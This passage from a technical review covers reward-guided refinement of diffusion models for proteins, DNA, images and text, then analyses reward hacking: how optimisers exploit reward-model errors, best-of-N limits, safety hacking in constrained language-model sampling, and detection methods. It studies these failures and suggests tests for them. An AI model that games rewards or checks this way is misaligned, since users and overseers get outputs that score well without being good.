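The accompanying theorem states that the final designs follow the tilted distribution if the initial designs do. To see why, suppose that a design x_0 has probability p(x_0) · exp(r(x_0)/a)/Z. After partial masking, the probability of a state x_K is

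p(x_K) · E[exp(r(x_0)/a) | x_K]/Z

Ideal reward-guided denoising would start from exactly this distribution at that level, so denoising leads back to the tilted distribution. The theorem thus shows that a round preserves the target once the designs have reached it. It doesn't show that poor initial designs will reach it, and the evidence for that is experimental.

The table shows median predicted scores. SVDD makes a single guided pass. The genetic algorithm proposes mutations with the same diffusion model and has the same compute budget as the refinement cycle.

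| Objective | SVDD | Genetic algorithm | Refinement cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein: match to a target pattern of helices and sheets | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Protein: distance from a target backbone, in ångströms (lower is better) | 8.2 | 6.3 | 1.68 |
| DNA: activity in HepG2 cells | 2.3 | 2.3 | 7.9 |
| DNA: activity in K562 cells | 1.3 | 2.2 | 7.4 |
| DNA: activity in SKNSH cells | 1.7 | 1.9 | 5.5 |

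A distance below 2 ångströms usually means that two structures are very similar, so the backbone result is a large improvement. The DNA sequences are enhancers, which regulate how active a gene is. The aim was high activity in one cell type and low activity in the other two. The refinement cycle and the genetic algorithm both started from sequences with low activity in those other two, so the genetic algorithm is the fairer comparison here too.

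All these numbers are predictions. A network called ESMFold estimated the protein structures. For DNA, Uehara and colleagues trained a predictor on measurements of about 700,000 sequences and used it both to guide the search and to score the results. A search that raises predicted activity far above what other methods reach may produce sequences unlike the predictor's training data, where its errors could be large. Flawed designs are also harder to spot than a sixth finger in a picture, because nobody can tell that a protein won't fold by reading its sequence.

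The generator's likelihood is a partial check, because a plausible sequence can still lack the desired function. For the backbone task, the average log-likelihood per amino acid was −3.51 with refinement and −3.59 with SVDD, so the higher reward didn't come with less plausible sequences. ESMFold also outputs a confidence score for a structure, but Uehara and colleagues included that score in the reward for two other protein tasks, so it isn't an independent check on those results.

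A second predictor could catch some errors with little extra effort, though it may make some of the same mistakes as the first. Laboratory experiments are the decisive test. For an enhancer, researchers would synthesise the DNA, insert it into all three cell types and measure its activity. For a protein, they would produce it and determine its structure.

### Text and image tokens

The same cycle can also work in the middle of a sampling run. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Test-Time Scaling of Discrete Diffusion through Iterative Refinement*, introduce IterRef, which masks some tokens of a half-finished text or image, fills them in again, and decides whether to keep the new version x′ or return to the old version x. The probability of keeping x′ is

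min(1, exp((r(x′) − r(x))/a))

An improvement is always kept, and a worse version sometimes is. This simple rule works because masking and refilling is reversible in a statistical sense. Let m be the more heavily masked state in between, and K(x, x′) the chance of going from x to x′. For a perfectly trained model,

p(x) · K(x, x′) = Σ_m p(m) · p(x|m) · p(x′|m)

Swapping x and x′ leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the model's own probabilities cancel and only the difference in reward remains. Repeating the step enough times produces samples from the tilted distribution, which acts as the anchor.

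However, IterRef's proof doesn't quite match its experiments. The method draws several candidates per round, and the description of the algorithm refers to reward-weighted selection among them. The proof covers only uniform selection, which is no better than drawing a single candidate.

Even so, refinement used compute well. Lee and colleagues optimised the CLIP score of images from MaskGIT, a token-based generator. IterRef reached 35.2 with eight times the compute of a single sample, while the best rival reached 34.8 with sixteen times. They also tested LLaDA, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on a reward for grammatical text. With the same budget, one round with 32 candidates scored 8.7, and eight rounds with four candidates each scored 85.3. But in the main comparison, best-of-N gained more than IterRef on this reward. Lee and colleagues suggest that LLaDA's text was already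 grammatical, so correcting unfinished text helped less.

IterRef was also used to make LLaDA's output less toxic, starting from 15 prompts chosen for their high toxicity. When IterRef ran with four times the usual compute, a classifier labelled fewer than 10% of the results toxic. LLaDA often achieved this by completing the sentence as if it were quoting somebody. That may be a real improvement in some contexts, but the classifier may also underrate the toxicity of text written in this style. Checking this would require human readers or a different classifier.

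### Does the reward transfer as well?

The algorithms transfer well beyond restoration. For example, Feynman-Kac steering and SVDD run on images, text and biological sequences with little change beyond the type of noise. Their settings, such as when to intervene, transfer less reliably. In image diffusion, the early steps determine much of the content, but when Lee and colleagues applied IterRef at only one point in text generation, late steps worked best for all four rewards they tested.

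There is much less evidence that a reward transfers, since nearly every task above needed a new one. In the most direct test, by Oshima and colleagues, weights fitted to prompts with high or medium motion still improved scores on a separate set of everyday video captions. But the best weights differed between prompt sets. Prompts for fast action needed more weight on the amount of motion than prompts for calmer scenes.

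A reward model can fail when it is reused on a new kind of data. Oshima and colleagues applied the Aesthetic Score, which rates still images, to video frames. It agreed fairly well with Gemini on calm scenes but less well on fast action, where motion blur and abrupt changes in composition can lower a frame's score even when the video is good. The reward model runs on the new data without an error, so only a comparison with independent judgements can reveal the problem.

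| Task | Anchor | Reward | Strongest independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image editing (RewardFlow) | Latent of the source image | Six scores for text match, location, objects and preference | PSNR outside the edited area |
| Text-to-video (beam search) | Candidates drawn from the model's own sampler | Weighted mix of six video metrics | Pairwise choices by three human raters |
| Video of a given subject (BridgeIV) | Photographs of the subject and the initial video | Similarity of latents and CLIP features | DINO similarity |
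| Protein design | Sequence model, with small changes per round | Properties of structures predicted by ESMFold | Likelihood under the sequence model; no test of function |
| DNA design | Sequence model and a start that meets the requirements | Predicted activity in three cell types | Likelihood under the sequence model; no test of function |
| Text and image tokens (IterRef) | Tilted distribution of the model | Text classifiers, perplexity or CLIP score | None in the main results |

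## Why does a rising reward stop meaning better output?

In many of the experiments above, the target reward rose much faster than any independent measure of quality, and in some of them quality fell. To see why, split an output's score r into its real quality q and an error e:

r = q + e

The reward r is the sum of an output's quality and the reward model's error. The optimiser receives only r, so a larger error raises the score as much as better quality does. Training makes the error small on outputs like the training data but doesn't limit it on other outputs, where some errors will be large and positive. A search that keeps raising r is likely to reach outputs with such errors.

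Errors alone don't make quality fall, though. Suppose that q and e are independent and normally distributed across a model's outputs for one prompt, with standard deviations σ_q and σ_e. Then, on average,

quality above the mean = σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²) · (score above the mean)

If quality and the reward model's error have equal standard deviations, half of any gain in reward is a gain in quality, however long the search runs. The other half is overestimation, because the candidate with the highest score usually got part of that score by luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Quality can fall only if the errors become larger or more common as the score rises.

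### A toy example

Take a generator that simply outputs its noise, x = z, where z contains two numbers. Let the true quality and the reward be

q = x_1 − x_2² and r = x_1 + 0.5x_2

The reward model's error is then

r − q = (x_2 + 0.25)² − 0.0625

Near x_2 = −0.25, the reward differs from the quality only by a small constant, as if all the training data had come from there. The error grows with the square of the distance from that point.

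The gradient of r is (1, 0.5) everywhere. Gradient ascent that starts at zero with a step size of 0.1 therefore reaches (0.1k, 0.05k) after k steps, where

r = 0.125k and q = 0.1k − 0.0025k²

| Step | Reward | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 3.75 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 5.00 | 0 |
| 60 | 7.50 | −3.00 |

Quality peaks at step 20 and is back to zero at step 40, but the reward rises by the same amount at every step, so the reward curve doesn't show when quality peaks.

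A small ascent step on the reward r changes the quality q by the step size times ∇q·∇r. In this example the dot product is 1 − x_2, which is positive until x_2 reaches 1 at step 20. With a real generator it becomes ∇qᵀJJᵀ∇r, where J is the generator's Jacobian. The generator therefore affects which changes are easy to make, but it can't guarantee that raising r also raises q.

### Why frozen weights don't prevent it

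The generator has learned to handle only white Gaussian noise. Tang and colleagues argue that optimisation can push the noise into regions that a Gaussian draw practically never reaches, where the network makes large errors. The generator can then produce outputs it wouldn't normally produce, even though its weights are frozen. An array of zeros is an extreme case. It has the highest probability density of any array, but its length is 0, whereas a random draw of 65,536 numbers almost always has a length close to 256.

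Reward gradients tend to produce such unusual noise. *NoiseTilt* (Hwang, Min and colleagues, 2026) points out that a raw reward gradient usually has spatial structure, which white noise lacks. It also shows that typical noise produces good images, while atypical noise produces artefacts. Correcting the noise's length isn't enough to make it typical again. Hwang and Sung demonstrate this with a latent that contains the letter "A", because rescaling the whole array leaves the letter in place.

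A large movement may barely change the latent's length. If the optimiser moves 65,536 numbers by a total distance of 20 along one fixed direction, the length typically grows from 256 to 256.8, which is within the usual variation between random draws. But fewer than one random draw in 10^88 would lie that far out in a given direction.

Noise that looks ordinary can also lead to an unusual image. Zhai and colleagues show pairs of images that differ markedly after a tiny change to the initial noise. They also prove, for a simplified sampler, that closeness in noise doesn't guarantee closeness in output. In each of its T steps, the sampler multiplies the state by a constant θ greater than 1 and adds fresh noise of size σ. If two starting points are a distance d apart, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their output distributions is

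θ^(2T) · (θ² − 1) / (2σ² · (θ^(2T) − 1)) · d²

The factor in front of d² has no upper limit as θ grows. This is a worst case, since the proof doesn't show how strongly a trained sampler magnifies changes, but it means a limit on the noise doesn't automatically limit the image.

### Selection has a limit that ascent lacks

Best-of-N leaves every candidate as an ordinary draw and only chooses among them, which limits how far it can shift the output distribution. Let u be the fraction of ordinary outputs that score lower than a given output. For a single random output, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of N, its density is N·u^(N−1), so the KL divergence from the model's usual distribution is

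∫ N·u^(N−1) · ln(N·u^(N−1)) du = ln N − (N − 1)/N

This is about 4.3 nats for N = 200 and only 8.2 for N = 10,000, where a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms. When outputs can tie, the formula is an upper limit, and the true value may be much lower. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example with only two equally likely outputs. Selection can at most choose the better one every time, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N becomes.

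Best-of-N can make any kind of output, however rare, at most N times as likely as before, because N draws are at most N times as likely as one draw to include it. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists bounds for a family of divergences, and the strictest divergence gives the same limit.

Gradient ascent has no such limit. Suppose the toy example starts from random Gaussian noise instead of zero. After k steps, ascent has moved the whole distribution by (0.1k, 0.05k). The KL divergence is half the squared length of that shift, or 0.00625k², which passes best-of-200's limit at step 27 and keeps growing. The table compares the two methods, with averages over random draws:

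| Search | Reward | Quality | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random draw | 0 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Best-of-60 | 2.59 | 0.16 | 3.1 |
| Best-of-200 | 3.07 | 0.12 | 4.3 |
| Best-of-10,000 | 4.31 | −0.34 | 8.2 |
| Ascent, 20 steps | 2.50 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Ascent, 40 steps | 5.00 | −1.00 | 10.0 |
| Ascent, 60 steps | 7.50 | −4.00 | 22.5 |

Best-of-N also hacks the reward, since its quality peaks at around 60 candidates. Quality then declines slowly, and selecting from 10,000 candidates still gives better quality than a single draw. At the same reward, ascent and selection give about the same quality. After 34 steps, for example, ascent has a reward of 4.25 and a quality of −0.49, close to the figures for best-of-10,000. Selection is safer in this example mainly because it can't push the reward very high. With a real generator, ascent can also produce unusual noise, a problem that can't arise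 here because the generator simply outputs its noise.

Fine-tuning may show a similar difference. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* cites earlier work hypothesising that methods with direct access to the reward gradient are more prone to hacking than reinforcement learning.

### How selection can still be hacked

A limit of a few nats leaves plenty of room for rare errors. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied language-model systems that discard answers a safety model rejects and return the remaining answer with the highest reward. Suppose that 1% of all answers are unsafe, pass the safety check and score higher than every safe answer. The system returns one of them whenever at least one appears among the N candidates, which has probability

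1 − 0.99^N

The chance that a kind of output with 1% probability appears at least once in N independent samples is 63% for N = 100, 87% for N = 200 and 99% for N = 500. The same arithmetic applies to an image generator if the reward model gives its highest scores to a flawed 1% of images. In the simplest case, with one flawed and one good kind of output, raising the flawed share of selected outputs from 1% to 87% requires a KL divergence of only 3.6 nats, well within the limit for N = 200.

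A reward model can have a low average error on a random test set and still fail in a search, because the search selects the cases that a random test rarely includes. Wachi and colleagues construct cases in which unsafe answers have a small probability ε and the typical errors of both models shrink in proportion to √ε. Searching over 1/ε candidates still gives at least a 63% chance of returning an unsafe answer.

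Whether a rising reward means better output depends on which outputs have the very highest scores. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, under certain conditions, true quality can follow one of four courses as the search gets stronger. It can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or keep falling. In the second case, the paper calls the point where quality starts to fall the hacking threshold.

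*Whether or Where?* (2026) links the result of best-of-N sampling to how often the reward model makes extreme errors. If quality is bounded and the errors are independent of it, the quality of the selected output can keep improving, level off, or fall back to the average of a single draw as N, the number of draws, grows. It falls back when extreme errors are common enough to determine which output scores highest, because the highest score is then unrelated to quality. Where the errors occur in the score range determines how large N must be before they matter. For example, a fault that affects only the top 0.1% of scores has little effect until N approaches 1,000.

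Sampling more candidates doesn't always lead to reward hacking, even when extreme scores are common. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) finds that best-of-N can keep improving as long as correct answers dominate the highest-scoring candidates. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds the opposite in models that control robots, where increasing N made selection more likely to pick candidates with overestimated scores.

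These results come from language models and robots, and there is less evidence for images. Zhai and colleagues used the Aesthetic Score to select images from Stable Diffusion v1.5, then had GPT-4o compare them with ordinary images from the same model. GPT-4o preferred the selected image 51% of the time when it was the best of 30 candidates, and 56% when it was the best of 40 or 50. The preference rate didn't fall as the number of candidates grew, but 45 prompts are too few to establish a trend.

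DNO raised the average Aesthetic Score to 9.04, compared with 6.11 for best-of-50 and 5.37 for the unoptimised model. Yet GPT-4o preferred DNO's images to the unoptimised ones in only 19 of 45 comparisons (42%), which could happen by chance even if the two were equally good. The large rise in score therefore produced no detectable improvement in the images, and may have made them worse.

### What hacked images look like

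The most direct failure is losing the subject of the prompt. When Zhai and colleagues used DNO to optimise the Aesthetic Score for the prompt "generate an image of a fly", it produced a high-scoring image with no fly in it. The Aesthetic Score does not depend on the prompt, so removing the fly did not lower the reward.

Another reward tested was darkness, defined as minus the average pixel value. DNO's images became almost completely black and left out details from the prompt, such as a white cat. The user wants a dark picture that still contains the cat, but white fur lowers the reward. A badly trained network isn't the cause, because this reward measures darkness exactly.

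Tang and colleagues chose prompts that conflict with the reward, because they make hacking easy to trigger and recognise. They rewarded brightness for prompts about black animals and darkness for prompts about white ones. After 50 steps of optimising brightness, a black duck had turned white. Without a penalty on the noise, these rewards also made the noise improbable much faster than the learned preference scores did. The brightness and darkness cases are therefore stress tests, and hacking should usually develop more slowly with an ordinary preference score.

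JPEG compressibility rewards an image for having a small file. When Zhai and colleagues used DNO to optimise this reward with prompts for a blue pig and a yellow rabbit, the images became nearly blank over 50 steps. JPEG needs very little data to store a uniform area, so a blank image earns close to the highest possible reward. The result also shows that an optimiser can hack a reward that has no usable gradient.

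With PickScore, the damage appears in the texture. Ye and colleagues ran DNO on SDXL for 30 steps and saw unnatural noise patterns in textured areas as optimisation continued. In four runs, PickScore rose by 3.0 to 3.8 points overall, though not at every step. One run peaked at 26.07 after 20 steps and ended at 25.57. PickScore takes the prompt as input, so an image that lost its subject would probably score lower, which may be why the damage appears in fine detail instead. The only evidence is the images themselves, since nobody rated them and the paper gives no held-out scores for them.

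Artefacts can also raise scores when the optimiser changes the generator's weights. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* reports that fine-tuned models produced unrealistic, artefact-heavy images that scored highly on a wide range of rewards. This suggests that much of the weakness is in the reward models, whichever optimiser is used.

### Where do the fine artefacts come from?

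The texture damage seems to conflict with the same paper's frequency analysis behind SES, which showed that high-frequency changes to the initial noise have little effect on the finished image. Yet Ye and colleagues also attribute reward hacking to high-frequency patterns.

One possible explanation is that the frequency result concerns only the initial noise, whereas DNO also optimises the noise added at later steps. The same kind of calculation can estimate how much that later noise matters. Assume that the latents are Gaussian, the network treats each frequency separately, and the stochastic sampler is perfectly trained. If a frequency has a signal-to-noise ratio of SNR partway through sampling, the share of its final power that is still undecided is

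1 / (1 + SNR)

In SDXL's latents, power is proportional to frequency^−1.29, so a frequency 16 times higher has about 36 times less power. When a coarse frequency reaches a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 10, only 9% of its power is still undecided and has to come from noise added later. At that point, the frequency 16 times higher has an SNR of 0.28, and 78% of its power is undecided. Late noise therefore has much more control over texture than over layout.

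Other work supports this. *NFCDS* (2026), an image restoration method, finds that the low frequencies of the noise added during sampling set the overall structure, while the high frequencies refine texture. *One Stone with Two Birds* (2025) measured sharpness, contrast and texture during denoising and found that all three rose steadily in the later steps. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey of fine-tuning, describes a related problem in which too much randomness during sampling leaves noise in the finished image. Reward models can then reward this noise as if it were texture detail.

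When Zhai and colleagues increased the number of sampling steps but kept the number of optimisation iterations fixed, DNO's Aesthetic Score rose substantially. They interpret this as a sign of reward hacking. More sampling steps give DNO more noise arrays to optimise, so the result fits the explanation, but it doesn't show which arrays were responsible.

Late noise can't be the whole explanation. One-step models don't have any, yet Hwang and Sung report that optimising their initial noise can also lead to unrealistic artefacts.

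High-frequency initial noise may still contribute to reward hacking. By the frequency formula, a change at 16 times the frequency still has about a sixth of the effect, and there are far more high-frequency directions than low-frequency ones. In the SES ablation, searching only the high frequencies still raised the Aesthetic Score. If a reward model is very sensitive to fine patterns, as Ye and colleagues argue, even weak control over them could be enough to exploit it.

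A large, structured change to the noise also breaks the formula's assumptions. The network's errors could then appear as fine texture even if the change was coarse. Freezing the high-frequency noise, as SES does, should therefore make such artefacts less likely but can't rule them out.

Late noise is thus a plausible cause of much of DNO's texture damage, but no published experiment has isolated its effect. A direct test would be to run DNO twice from the same starting noise, once with the last few noise arrays frozen, and compare images with equal PickScores. Late noise would be the main cause if freezing those arrays removed most of the artefacts, but if they remained, the cause would have to lie in the earlier noise or in the network's response to it.

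## How can reward hacking be detected?

The target reward rises with or without hacking, so detecting hacking requires other evidence about the output. This can come from a second reward model, ordinary images by the same generator, a judge or, in restoration, the original scene. Each of these can miss different kinds of hacking.

### Held-out rewards

The most common check is to score the optimised outputs with reward models that the optimiser didn't use. Ye and colleagues did this in five experiments with SES, their search over low-frequency noise. They optimised a different reward in each experiment (the CLIP score, PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward or the Aesthetic Score) and scored the images with the other four. They reasoned that images that exploit one reward model usually score much worse on the others. SES generally beat the other search methods on the held-out rewards as well as on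 the target, so they concluded that the images really had improved.

The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Ye and colleagues published these results only as bar charts. They also left DNO out of their main comparisons because its image quality was unstable. A test of a detector should include at least one known case of hacking, but these experiments don't show whether the check would have caught the damaged textures they found in DNO's images.

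The choice of reward models is another weakness. Four of the five are built on CLIP, so in 12 of the 20 pairings of a target with a held-out reward, both models have the same kind of backbone. To see why this matters, suppose that two scorers compute the same features φ of an image and weight them differently:

target = w·φ and check = v·φ

A small gradient step on the target changes the check by the step size times vᵀKw, where w and v are the target's and the check's weights on the features φ, and K describes how easily each feature can be changed through the latent. Both sets of weights come from human preferences, so v and w usually point in similar directions, and the check tends to rise with the target whether or not the picture has improved. A fault in the picture that doesn't change φ won't change either score.

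Real scorers differ more than this. Training PickScore and HPSv2 changed their encoders, and Zhai and colleagues note that both use a larger version of CLIP than the Aesthetic Score does. But models with the same pretraining can still share errors.

The toy example from the previous section shows two ways a check can fail. The reward was x_1 + 0.5x_2, the true quality was x_1 − x_2², and gradient ascent reached (0.1k, 0.05k) after k steps. The table adds two possible checks.

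| Step | Reward | Quality | Check A: x_1 + 0.2x_2 | Check B: x_1 − 0.5x_2² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 1.50 |
| 40 | 5.00 | 0 | 4.40 | 2.00 |
| 60 | 7.50 | −3.00 | 6.60 | 1.50 |

Check A gives x_2 less weight than the reward does, but it also wrongly rewards a large x_2, so it keeps rising for as long as the optimiser runs. Check B includes half of the true penalty on x_2, so it eventually falls. However, it peaks at step 40, when quality has already dropped back to its starting value. A held-out score that detects reward hacking may therefore still detect it too late.

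Checks built on CLIP can nevertheless catch obvious hacking. In *DeRaDiff*, Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned SDXL several times with different weights β on the penalty for moving away from the original model. They describe the model with β = 500 as moderately reward-hacked. Its PickScore was 0.2273, while the five models with β between 1,000 and 10,000 scored from 0.2308 to 0.2314. The gap to the lowest of those five is only 1.5%, but about six times the spread among them. HPSv2 and the CLIP score also fell below the range of the other models. A change in a held-out score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the score varies among acceptable outputs.

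This was probably an easier case than latent optimisation. Manujith and colleagues name Diffusion-DPO as the training method, which learns from chosen and rejected images and doesn't directly raise any of the three scores.

### When the target climbs and the check stays flat

A falling held-out score is a clear warning, but a flat one is harder to interpret. When Hwang and Sung optimised the Aesthetic Score on FLUX-schnell, it rose by 2.9 points while PickScore barely changed. Several explanations fit:

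- The pictures improved in a way that PickScore hardly measures.
- The optimiser exploited errors in the Aesthetic Score without doing visible harm.
- Some aspects of the pictures improved and others got worse, and the effects cancelled out.
- Some prompts gained and others lost, leaving the average unchanged.

Ordinary samples can help tell these apart. If two scores have a correlation of ρ across a model's normal images for one prompt, an image k standard deviations above average on the target score should be about ρk standard deviations above average on the held-out score. Hwang and Sung's final score is roughly 12 standard deviations above the mean, so even with a correlation of only 0.2, PickScore should have risen by about 2.4 of its own standard deviations. A flat PickScore would mean that the optimised images reached their high reward differently from attractive ordinary images. The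 straight-line relationship may not hold so far from the mean, so a flat PickScore would be a reason to inspect the images, not proof of hacking. Counting the prompts that got worse on the held-out score would test the last explanation directly.

Hwang and Sung restricted this comparison to results in which PickScore had not fallen, which may partly explain why PickScore stayed flat. Across all four targets, they report no significant loss in the held-out rewards compared with unoptimised images.

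The other plots show target and held-out scores after 200 iterations, for four targets and a range of learning rates. These final scores are useful for comparing methods, but they don't show when the two scores began to diverge during a run. A held-out score that rose for 50 iterations and then fell back to its starting value would look the same as one that never changed.

### Distance from the unoptimised model

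Another group of detectors measures drift by comparing optimised images with ordinary ones. CMMD does this with CLIP's image features. For a set of optimised images X and a set of ordinary images Y, it is, up to a constant factor,

average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

where k is a similarity that is highest when two images have the same features. The result is close to zero if images from different sets are as similar, on average, as images from the same set.

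Zhai and colleagues compared images optimised for the Aesthetic Score with 900 ordinary images from Stable Diffusion v1.5, 20 for each of 45 animal prompts. DNO's images had a CMMD of 0.281, compared with 0.063 for images from their own method, MIRA. DNO's higher CMMD agrees with the visible damage in its images. The comparison is reasonably independent because MIRA doesn't optimise CMMD.

A small distance doesn't show that the images improved, since leaving them unchanged would give the smallest distance. MIRA raised the Aesthetic Score only from 5.367 to 5.646, less than best-of-50 did, so part of its advantage may come from changing the images less. The CMMD of a fresh set of unoptimised images would be a useful baseline, because sampling error alone can produce a difference between two sets.

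CMMD also responds weakly when only some of the images have drifted. If a fraction f of a set comes from a drifted distribution and the rest are ordinary, the CMMD is f² times its value for a fully drifted set. If 10% of the images were like DNO's, the CMMD would be only about 0.003. If 47% were, it would be about 0.063, the same as MIRA's. Nothing suggests that MIRA's images were such a mixture, but the CMMD alone can't rule it out.

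Zhai and colleagues also tracked drift during optimisation with an estimate based on the model's score function, the gradient of its log-density. With z_0 as the original noise and z as the optimised noise, the estimate is the average of

Σ_t σ_t² · (‖score at x_t, starting from z_0‖² − ‖score at x_t, starting from z‖²)

The estimated Kullback–Leibler divergence grew steadily for DNO and stayed near zero for MIRA. But MIRA's objective penalises this same quantity, so the flat curve shows that the optimiser kept the penalty low and is not an independent check for reward hacking. The estimate also sometimes fell slightly below zero, which a true Kullback–Leibler divergence can't do. Zhai and colleagues attribute this to sampling error. Two different images can also have the same estimated value, because the formula compares only the sizes of the scores and not their directions.

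FID, an older measure of the distance between image sets, has a similar problem with mild cases. Manujith and colleagues used it to measure hacking in three of their fine-tuned models, using a model they considered healthy (β = 2,000) as the reference. They then blended each hacked model with the original SDXL during sampling to imitate the healthy model, and measured FID again.

| Model | FID from the healthy model | FID after blending |
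|---|---|---|
| Severely hacked, β = 250 | 72.98 | 50.71 |
| Moderately hacked, β = 500 | 61.61 | 47.13 |
| Mildly hacked, β = 750 | 50.04 | 48.43 |

FID ranks the three models in the expected order. But the mildly hacked model's score of 50.04 is within the blended models' range, so a value near 50 could indicate either mild hacking or a successful repair. Each comparison used only 1,000 prompts, and FID is biased upwards on small samples, which probably explains much of why even the lowest scores are high. The labels also follow β, which directly controls drift, so their agreement with FID doesn't show that people would rank the models the same way.

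These distances compare two distributions, so they can't flag a single hacked image. A program could measure how far an image lies from ordinary ones, but that distance would also be large for an excellent, unusual picture. It might be small for a hacked picture with ordinary features, such as an attractive landscape without the fly the prompt asked for.

### Model judges and human judges

A judge compares whole images and can detect faults that no reward model was trained to penalise. Zhai and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge for most of their comparisons. The table shows how often it chose the first method's image when the images were generated with Stable Diffusion v1.5 for three targets.

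| Comparison | Aesthetic Score | Brightness | Darkness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNO against the unoptimised model, one animal | 42% | 76% | 67% |
| MIRA against the unoptimised model, one animal | 60% | 91% | 89% |
| MIRA against DNO, one animal | 80% | 78% | 64% |
| MIRA against DNO, two animals | 77% | 58% | 67% |
| MIRA against DNO, animal and object | 68% | 78% | 72% |

The last three rows are averages over five random seeds, with standard errors between 2 and 7 percentage points. MIRA led DNO in all nine of these comparisons, but the 58% result is too close to an even split to be convincing on its own.

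The first row is better evidence about hacking, because a win over another optimiser doesn't show that either one improved on the original image. It also exposes a weakness of this judge, which preferred DNO's images 76% of the time for brightness and 67% for darkness, although the published examples include images that are almost completely white or black. This happens because the instructions name the target reward and ask GPT-4o to choose the image that maximises it while still matching the prompt. The judge therefore gives credit for the quantity the optimiser has exploited. A judge that isn't told the target is safer for detecting hacking.

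The judge's instructions could also favour MIRA. As lower-priority criteria, they list soft, natural light as desirable and vivid colours, heavy sharpening, distorted shapes and missing texture as faults. These faults are common symptoms of reward hacking, so listing them makes the judge more sensitive to it. But the judge may also mark down a picture that is vivid because the user wanted it that way, and could miss hacking that produces muted colours.

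Zhai and colleagues checked the main result by asking people to compare two images for the same prompt, shown in random order. Participants said which image they would rather receive, weighing faithfulness to the prompt against looks. A vote for neither or both counted as half a win.

| Generator | Target | Comparison | MIRA's share of human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | Aesthetic Score | MIRA against DNO | 80.30% |
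| SDXL | HPSv2 | MIRA against DNO | 55.75% |
| SDXL-Turbo | HPSv2 | MIRA against ReNO | 63.35% |

In the first case, people and GPT-4o reached almost the same figure, about 80%. The question to the participants didn't list any symptoms of hacking, so the wording of GPT-4o's instructions probably didn't cause that result. However, the two may still have disagreed on individual images.

MIRA's lead over DNO on SDXL is much less certain. Zhai and colleagues limited the studies to 100 participants and 50 images. The small number of images is the bigger limitation, because extra votes on the same images don't show how MIRA would do on other prompts. If there were 50 pairs and MIRA's share of the votes varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the standard error would be about 3.5 points, and 55.75% would be only 1.6 standard errors above an even split. The other two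 results would be clear by the same calculation.

A smaller lead could also mean there was less hacking to notice, since HPSv2, unlike the Aesthetic Score, takes the prompt into account, and SDXL is a stronger generator. People are also likely to miss small artefacts when they look quickly at reduced images, so they should see full-size crops if texture damage is the concern.

### Prompt adherence, diversity and ground truth

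If the optimiser has dropped something the prompt asked for, a direct test of the content is more sensitive than a general quality score. Zhai and colleagues used CLIPScore to test images optimised for the Aesthetic Score, and found 22.96 for DNO, 24.07 for best-of-50 and 25.96 for MIRA. Their table gives no score for the unoptimised model, so it doesn't show how far DNO's score had fallen. CLIPScore separated the methods even though it used the same size of CLIP model as the Aesthetic Score, because the Aesthetic Score ignores the prompt. A low CLIPScore is therefore still a warning sign when the two share a backbone, although a high one is less reassuring than it would be from an independent model.

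Definite answers to questions about an image are easier to interpret than a similarity score. For the prompt about a fly, a multimodal model can answer whether the picture contains a fly. For "three red cups", separate questions can cover the object, the number and the colour. This catches missing content in a single image, but not damaged texture or strange light. If the optimiser already uses the same model's answers as a reward, as RewardFlow does in image editing, the questions are no longer an independent check.

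Diversity measures can detect another symptom of reward hacking, in which many outputs converge on one high-scoring look. Ye and colleagues plotted the average LPIPS distance between pairs of images against the Aesthetic Score, every 20 reward evaluations up to 200. The plot shows when searches reach the same score with different amounts of variety.

Hwang and Sung used two other measures on 1,125 images optimised for the Aesthetic Score. The Inception Score is high when a classifier assigns each image to a class with high confidence and the set covers many classes. The Vendi Score estimates the effective number of distinct images from their pairwise similarities, so it is 1 if all the images are identical.

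| Images | Inception Score | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised, same starting noise | 22.33 | 6.42 |
| Unoptimised, different starting noise | 21.57 | 6.61 |
| Optimised with gradient preconditioning | 21.10 | 6.97 |

The optimised images have a slightly lower Inception Score and a slightly higher Vendi Score than either unoptimised set, so there is no sign of a general collapse in diversity. But when a set covers many prompts, its score depends mostly on the differences between prompts. All the pictures of cats could become nearly identical while still looking different from the pictures of whales. Comparing images made from different noise samples for one prompt is therefore a better test. Even then, artefacts that vary from image to image can raise a diversity score, and a precise prompt can lower it without any reward hacking.

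Image restoration allows a stronger test for reward hacking, because benchmarks include the original image. For example, when restorers were fine-tuned to raise their CLIPIQA scores, the hacking showed up as worsening LPIPS, which measures perceptual distance from the original. In real use there is no original to compare against, and an output that agrees with the degraded input can still contain an invented letter or face.

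### A test protocol

The following protocol combines these detectors so that one can catch what another misses.

1. **Measure the normal range.** Before optimising, generate about 20 ordinary images for each test prompt and score them with the target and every check. Record the mean, the standard deviation and the correlation with the target.
2. **Choose checks that fail differently.** Include at least one held-out reward with a different backbone from the target, and questions about the content of the prompt. Set one judge aside, and don't use it for tuning, choosing checkpoints or comparing settings.
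3. **Log every iteration.** Record the target and held-out scores for each prompt separately, and save the image. The optimiser has already generated it in methods that score finished images, so the main extra work is running the other scorers.
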